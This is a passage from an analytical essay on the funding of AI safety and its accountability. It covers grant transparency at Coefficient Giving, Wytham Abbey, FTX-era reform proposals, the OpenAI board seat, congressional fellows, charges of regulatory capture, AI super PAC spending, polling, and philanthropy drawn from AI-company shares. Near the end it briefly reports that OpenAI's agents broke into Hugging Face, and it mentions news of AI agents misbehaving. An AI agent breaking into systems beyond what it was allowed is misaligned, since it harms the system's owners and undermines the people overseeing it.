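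Until mid-2025, Coefficient Giving still published a page with a brief summary for most grants. It now publishes a database entry instead, usually within a few months, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. It leaves out a few grants when publication could endanger the grantees, invade their privacy or make their work much less effective. The first two reasons are hard to object to, but the third can cover politically sensitive work, which outsiders have the strongest reasons to examine.

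Outsiders can therefore usually find out who got the money and how much, but often not why. They also can't see most conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving handles these internally. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list relevant relatives, partners, close friends and financial interests at least once a year, and the legal team may recommend an independent reviewer or make the investigator step aside.

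### Wytham Abbey

The best-known test of this openness was Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy agreed to help the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several leading EA projects, buy it as a conference venue. The charity completed the purchase in April 2022 without a formal announcement, and many effective altruists first heard about it from the press or social media. Open Philanthropy had not yet published its page on the grant because of a backlog. The Open Philanthropy officer who investigated the grant also sat on the charity's board, which she disclosed when she defended the purchase.

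Good Ventures puts the two grants at £17.3 million, including money for renovation and running costs. Max Daniel, who did most of the later evaluation for Open Philanthropy, recommended that Open Philanthropy stop funding the project and that the charity sell the house. Berger wrote that the grant would not have met the higher bar Open Philanthropy set after FTX collapsed. He also regretted not objecting at the time to something people could mock as an "effective altruist castle". A commenter on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* complained that the sale was really about public relations.

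Effective Ventures eventually sold the house for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The £11.4 million difference between the grants and the sale price is larger than the loss on the building, because part of the grants paid for renovation and operations.

Public criticism probably contributed to the sale. But the funder and the charity made every decision, and no outsider could have forced them to sell or penalised them for the purchase. Disclosure without sanctions is not accountability in the sense used here, though it can help people who have the power to impose sanctions to use it. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has powers over Effective Ventures but no comparable power over Moskovitz and Tuna. It investigated the charity after FTX's bankruptcy and found weaknesses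 in its governance, which the trustees had tried to fix promptly.

### FTX and the demands for reform

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and a US court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. His Future Fund had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. Some grantees had made plans around money that never arrived, and others faced demands to return what they had received. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, so Berger's team cut its forecast of future funding for the field by more than half. The logarithmic formula implies that this made each remaining dollar more than twice as valuable. The field also became even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

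*How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) said FTX's collapse vindicated the view that institutions, rather than well-meaning individuals, must restrain excessive risk-taking. A vote on the Future Fund's grants probably would not have exposed a fraud inside the exchange. Better checks on donors, and less dependence on any one of them, might have limited the damage.

Cremer proposed specific institutional reforms in *EA Structural Reforms*, which she wrote, with input from Kemp, for funders who had said they wanted to support criticism of EA. She wanted protection for whistleblowers and detailed reporting of conflicts of interest. She also wanted each EA institution to halve its reliance on EA money within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders too.

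She also proposed that effective altruists make funding decisions collectively within five years. They would begin with small pots of money in a safe cause area and try different methods. Each method would include a public debate followed by a vote, perhaps a quadratic one, in which each extra vote for the same option uses more credits than the last. Subject experts would always have a weighted role. In a parallel experiment, randomly chosen effective altruists would review the decisions of an existing funding committee.

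About ten anonymous effective altruists went further in January 2023 with *Doing EA Better*, a post of over 20,000 words, mostly written before FTX collapsed. They argued that a small, like-minded group of funders would miss important risks and that researchers kept quiet for fear of losing grants. They repeated the demand for collective funding decisions within five years. They also wanted the big funders to split into smaller independent organisations within three years, and donors to commit a large part of their wealth to trusts that EA bodies would control.

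### Who would get a vote?

*The EA community does not own its donors' money* answered that same month that Moskovitz and Tuna had taken advice from effective altruists without promising them control. It argued that organisations boycotting Open Philanthropy to press for that control would risk their staff's jobs and frighten off new donors. It also argued that Open Philanthropy's leaders knew far more about the subject than a randomly chosen panel would. As a compromise, it suggested more community input into EA Funds, a set of grantmaking funds that Effective Ventures ran.

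Moskovitz commented under the post that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal, partly because he disliked having the responsibility, but couldn't see who would vote. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, who now favours choosing decision-makers by lottery. Rosenstein thought an electorate would work only if it covered a geographic area or the whole world. With so much money at stake, Moskovitz expected people to join just to capture it, and he doubted that a membership fee would stop them. He also feared that voters would drift towards popular causes such as climate change.

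*Doing EA Better* replied that its proposal was never meant to admit anyone who asked. People could qualify to vote by, for example, giving away part of their income for some years or working at an EA organisation, and a lottery would then choose a few of them. This would guard against infiltration unless infiltrators became a large share of the whole membership. If 500 of 5,000 qualified members were infiltrators and the lottery picked 50 people, it would pick five infiltrators on average, and the chance that they would form a majority is far below one in a billion.

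Berger's objection is harder to meet. He didn't see why democratic principles would give power to effective altruists, a self-selected group. If people have a right to a say because a decision affects them, that right belongs to far more people than EA's members. Another commenter argued that an effective altruist has no better claim to decide how to distribute bed nets than the Kenyans who would sleep under them. The reformers could make their electorate safer by making it harder to join, but it would then resemble the public even less. Berger was more sympathetic to the idea that more decision-makers might make better decisions, though he thought this was an argument for regranting or forecasting tournaments.

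Habryka disagreed with the post's title. He argued that many effective altruists had given up well-paid careers to do the work, on the understanding that others would earn or raise the money and both groups would share control of it. The workers can't easily recover the earnings they gave up, while the donors can decide at any time to keep their money. He concluded that the workers have a substantial claim on the funds, though he found Open Philanthropy's case messier. He had made such a sacrifice himself, so he had a stake in the argument.

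His conclusion wasn't democratic either. He wanted each person's influence to reflect how much good they had already done. Someone would have to measure that good, and the result would probably be to concentrate influence among a few people. His argument is most convincing where donors and workers actually had an understanding. It doesn't support giving influence to members of the public, who had no such understanding with donors.

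### Regranting and the reforms so far

Regranting, which gives other people budgets to award as they judge best, avoids the problem of defining an electorate. The Future Fund used it widely before the collapse, although its staff still had to approve the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also relies on several people's recommendations. Open Philanthropy, with the donor Lucinda Southworth, completed a $150 million Regranting Challenge in 2023 for grantmakers at other organisations. But that money went to problems such as malnutrition, education and climate change, and the main funder still chose the grantmakers. Regranting can correct one person's blind spots, but it does not make anyone answerable to the public.

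Other effective altruists suggested letting the community vote on grants close to Open Philanthropy's funding bar, or letting people bet against grants they expected to fail. Voting on borderline grants would risk little, since the funder estimates that they are barely better or worse than the alternatives. The EA Forum has held donation elections, in which its users vote on how to divide a small fund, but no large existential-risk funder appears to have let a vote decide its grants.

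The reforms that did happen mostly separated organisations from each other. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism examined possible changes with two colleagues from other organisations, one of them from Open Philanthropy (Wise 2023, *Project on organizational reforms in EA*). MacAskill called for more large donors, a regranting programme and the separation of projects from Effective Ventures in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*. EA Funds began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy in 2023 while arranging matching money from it, according to calebp (2023), *EA Funds organisational update*. Effective Ventures has been turning its projects into independent organisations and expects to close in 2026 or later. Coefficient now generally discourages its staff from sitting on grantees' boards, which would make a repeat of the Wytham arrangement less likely.

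The three-year deadline for splitting up the big funders passed in January 2026. Coefficient has divided its grantmaking into separate funds, but they share a chief executive and the donors still sit on its boards. It has also brought in more outside donors, as many reformers wanted. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025) links that change to Good Ventures nearing its founders' planned level of spending, so the donors' finances may have influenced it more than the reformers did.

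## What the money has done in AI companies and in politics

### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI later reported raising about $130 million in donations in total, so this grant was nearly a quarter of the total. Karnofsky also got a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money would pay for. Open Philanthropy's staff thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and they wanted a say in how it handled safety.

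The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could see the conflict of interest but could do nothing about it, and five months later Open Philanthropy stopped publicly disclosing such ties. The Amodeis later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

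Karnofsky has said that the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. Outsiders can hardly check this, because board discussions are private. Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership each year, and more thoroughly after three years, to see whether it had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. It does not appear to have published the results.

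In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four had ties to EA: Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. The other two were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who also sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. A law firm that reviewed the removal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety.

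The directors could dismiss the person they oversaw, a power Open Philanthropy's critics do not have over it. The directors lost because OpenAI could not run without its staff and investors, who sided with Altman. By then Open Philanthropy had no representative on the board, so its $30 million had not bought lasting control. Still, four people had tried to replace the head of the world's best-known AI company without giving the public an example of what he had done wrong, and many of the people who stopped them owned shares in the company.

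### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in government. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported for Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon, a nonprofit, in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Each of the three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

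Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this network would draw Congress's attention away from the harms of existing systems. Gebru had a similar fear about research. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 complicates the claim about screening. It said that the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not tell Bordelon how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

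Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed out that other groups pay for congressional fellows, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). AAAS sent its first fellows to Congress in 1973, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health funder with views on health policy, has supported fellows there for about as long. Of the two, AAAS is less like Horizon, because many scientific societies sponsor its fellows, whereas Horizon started with one funder. But having many sponsors doesn't remove conflicts of interest. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for AAAS's AI fellows in the Senate. Stretton's objection applies at least as strongly to those companies, since they stood to gain or lose money from laws on AI.

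The public has a better check here than it had at OpenAI. Senators supervise the fellows and can ignore their advice, and voters can remove senators. The check works only if people know who is paying, which is why David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure. Bordelon showed that the fellows had access, including to a closed Senate forum on AI, but did not identify any provision a fellow had written.

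### The Future of Life Institute's endowment

In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that its creators had sent him unasked. The institute's revenue rose from less than $0.5 million in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. It ended 2021 with $537 million in assets, far more than any other advocacy group in the field.

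It has since spent much more on trying to change public opinion and policy. Its expenses rose from $17.4 million in 2024 (tax filings in ProPublica, *Future Of Life Institute*) to $46.2 million in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $26.7 million went to other charities and $5.8 million to marketing and communications (Future of Life Institute, *Financial Statements* for 2025). The total for policy work is unclear because the accounts don't separate it from research. In February 2026 the institute announced a campaign for AI regulation that could cost up to $8 million and would begin in five states (Hardin 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*).

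The audited accounts also show that 99% of the institute's 2025 revenue came from one donor. This was almost certainly the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit (not Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure) that gave the institute $45.2 million. The institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board, so the money seems to be the endowment moving between related organisations rather than new support that a donor could withhold.

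Buterin has publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute's turn to political campaigning. He worries that large sums behind coordinated political action can provoke a backlash and lead to authoritarian, fragile solutions. But he can't do much about it. The institute's *Finances* describes his gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Five directors, including Tallinn, make sure that the institute's policy positions fit its mission.

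Critics of Moskovitz and Tuna complain that grantees depend on a donor who can change his mind. The Future of Life Institute doesn't depend on a donor in this way, but it is hardly more accountable, because the one outsider who might have restrained it gave up his leverage in 2021. Its independence does mean that it can afford to refuse money from AI companies, as it does.

### The charge of regulatory capture

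Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the firms or interests it is meant to restrain. Andreessen made the best-known version of this charge against AI safety advocates in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old account of Prohibition, in which Baptists made the moral case for banning alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In AI, he argued, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed in catastrophe, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He suspected that people who received salaries or grants to warn about AI were bootleggers too.

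David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, brought the argument to the White House. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. In September 2026, after Altman and Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development, he dismissed the alarm as a political ploy by major players. He also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new push for regulation, was "orchestrated" (Hallas 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

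That month the administration criticized effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military (Forlini 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Fox News carried accusations that Moskovitz's network was behind a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism" (Mizell 2026, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*). Andreessen had explained who would profit and how, but much of the September campaign attacked a philosophy, and people can hold an unpopular philosophy without capturing any institution.

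Some facts support Andreessen's version. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, was one of the company's four directors. Moskovitz said that any returns from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Raji told Bordelon that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Levine said that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich firms while leaving smaller ones alone.

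Levine's answer depends on how legislators write the rules. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in revenue spends 10% of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion spends 0.1%. Exempting the start-up would give it the advantage instead. California's SB 1047, which the political arm of the Open Philanthropy-funded Center for AI Safety co-sponsored in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Incumbents don't usually fight rules designed to protect them, so the bill is poor evidence of capture. But Anthropic has been friendlier to regulation than its rivals, and could still gain from rules that suited its way of working better than theirs.

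### The industry's own spending

AI companies and investors have funded politics much more directly. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports lighter regulation, and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) listed $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $12.5 million each from Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president is paying to defeat strict rules, which makes it strange to accuse the industry of secretly wanting them.

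A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on that year's congressional primaries. They spent about 42% of it on one New York candidate, Alex Bores, whom one network supported and the other opposed. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million. That total also includes money from Anthropic, so it measures the industry's political giving as a whole and not just its campaign against regulation.

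Coefficient's expected AI budget for 2026 is several times larger than that, but it pays for a great deal of research and training. The $2.9 billion in Weiss-Blatt's map also includes such work, so it isn't a measure of political spending either. The super PACs aren't always open with voters about what they want on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praises a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that praises a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

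### What the public thinks

Many people besides wealthy donors worry about AI risk. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Of all respondents, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The 63% included majorities of both Harris and Trump voters. Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48% to 31%. The pollster, a London firm called Public First, happens to share its name with the super PAC network.

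So the complaint that donors spend money on worries most people don't share is now weak for AI, however strong it was in 2017. Berger's description of the work as "non-majoritarian" also looks dated, at least as it applies to the worry itself. The public leans towards caution on particular policies too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

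People can share the donors' worry about AI without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters a few months earlier, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People's main fear may also differ from the donors'. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents.

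The donors may also have partly created the agreement by paying for years of research and publicity about the danger. Their spending can't fully explain it, because the September polls followed warnings from the companies' chief executives and news of AI agents misbehaving. Neither explanation easily accounts for the partisan pattern. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

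Even if the public had reached its view unaided, the pollsters did not ask whether Moskovitz and Tuna should choose the grants. Representatives have to worry about losing voters' support, but the donors could carry on as before if public opinion turned against AI safety next year. Their own argument for backing neglected causes implies that they probably should continue.

### Money from AI companies' shares

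The next large fortunes in the field come from the companies that safety researchers are trying to keep in check. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In October 2026 the company announced a public benefit fund holding 5% of its shares, and in November it listed on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, the fund would be worth $75 billion.

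Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so most of the rules that bind private foundations won't apply to it. Anthropic says the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying or political giving. It suggests the money might help with AI's effects on jobs, and it expects to keep much of its safety research inside the company.

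The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Olson puts the stake at $130 billion, but Campaign Legal Center valued OpenAI at close to $1 trillion in September, which would make the stake worth about twice as much. The foundation formally controls the company because it can appoint the company's board. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on that board, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), so they are largely overseeing themselves. Public officials did have a say in this case, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the restructuring that created the arrangement (The Chronicle of Philanthropy).

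Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and only part of the money would go to AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that if nonprofits that scrutinise AI companies get more of their money from AI shares, their budgets will rise and fall with the companies' value. One such nonprofit is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

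An effective altruist made the fuller argument earlier in 2026. EA persuaded people that AI safety was important, so some of them went to work at AI companies and became rich. They now give to organisations that their friends and colleagues respect, including ones that evaluate their employers. Without any donor having to threaten anyone, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued growth attract more of its employees' money than groups that want Anthropic to stop. On this view, the harm begins once an evaluator depends too heavily on its donors to publish a finding that threatened them, even if it has no such finding. The writer compares this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs, which would be a problem even if the drugs worked and the researchers were honest.

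Several things work against the AI companies' influence. Governments have begun to fund their own evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and older foundations have entered the field. Anthropic's employees disagree with each other, and some may well fund the company's critics. A donor who has sold her shares and bought an index fund has much less reason to protect her former employer, though she may still believe in it. But Williams argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement has already grown too close to the companies.

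The effective altruist who warned of capture predicted that over the next five years, money from Anthropic equity would grow to more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. Funding for groups that recommend binding limits on frontier AI would grow more slowly than the field's funding overall. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, would grow more slowly than evaluators aligned with Anthropic unless it found substantial government or other non-industry money. The warning would be wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than half the funding and the field's findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

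The 40% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. The philanthropic funders in the earlier table expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. If none of that came from Anthropic shares and those funders kept their giving the same, new Anthropic money would pass 40% of the total at about $1.2 billion a year, which is 3% of Berger's $40 billion. That could happen without any evaluator softening a report. The threshold also overlaps with the test for being wrong, since both would be met if Anthropic money supplied 45% of the total and non-industry sources 55%.

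The prediction about groups that want binding limits is more informative because it concerns what donors reward. Checking it would require knowing which grants came from Anthropic shares, but donors can keep that out of the public record by giving through donor-advised funds.
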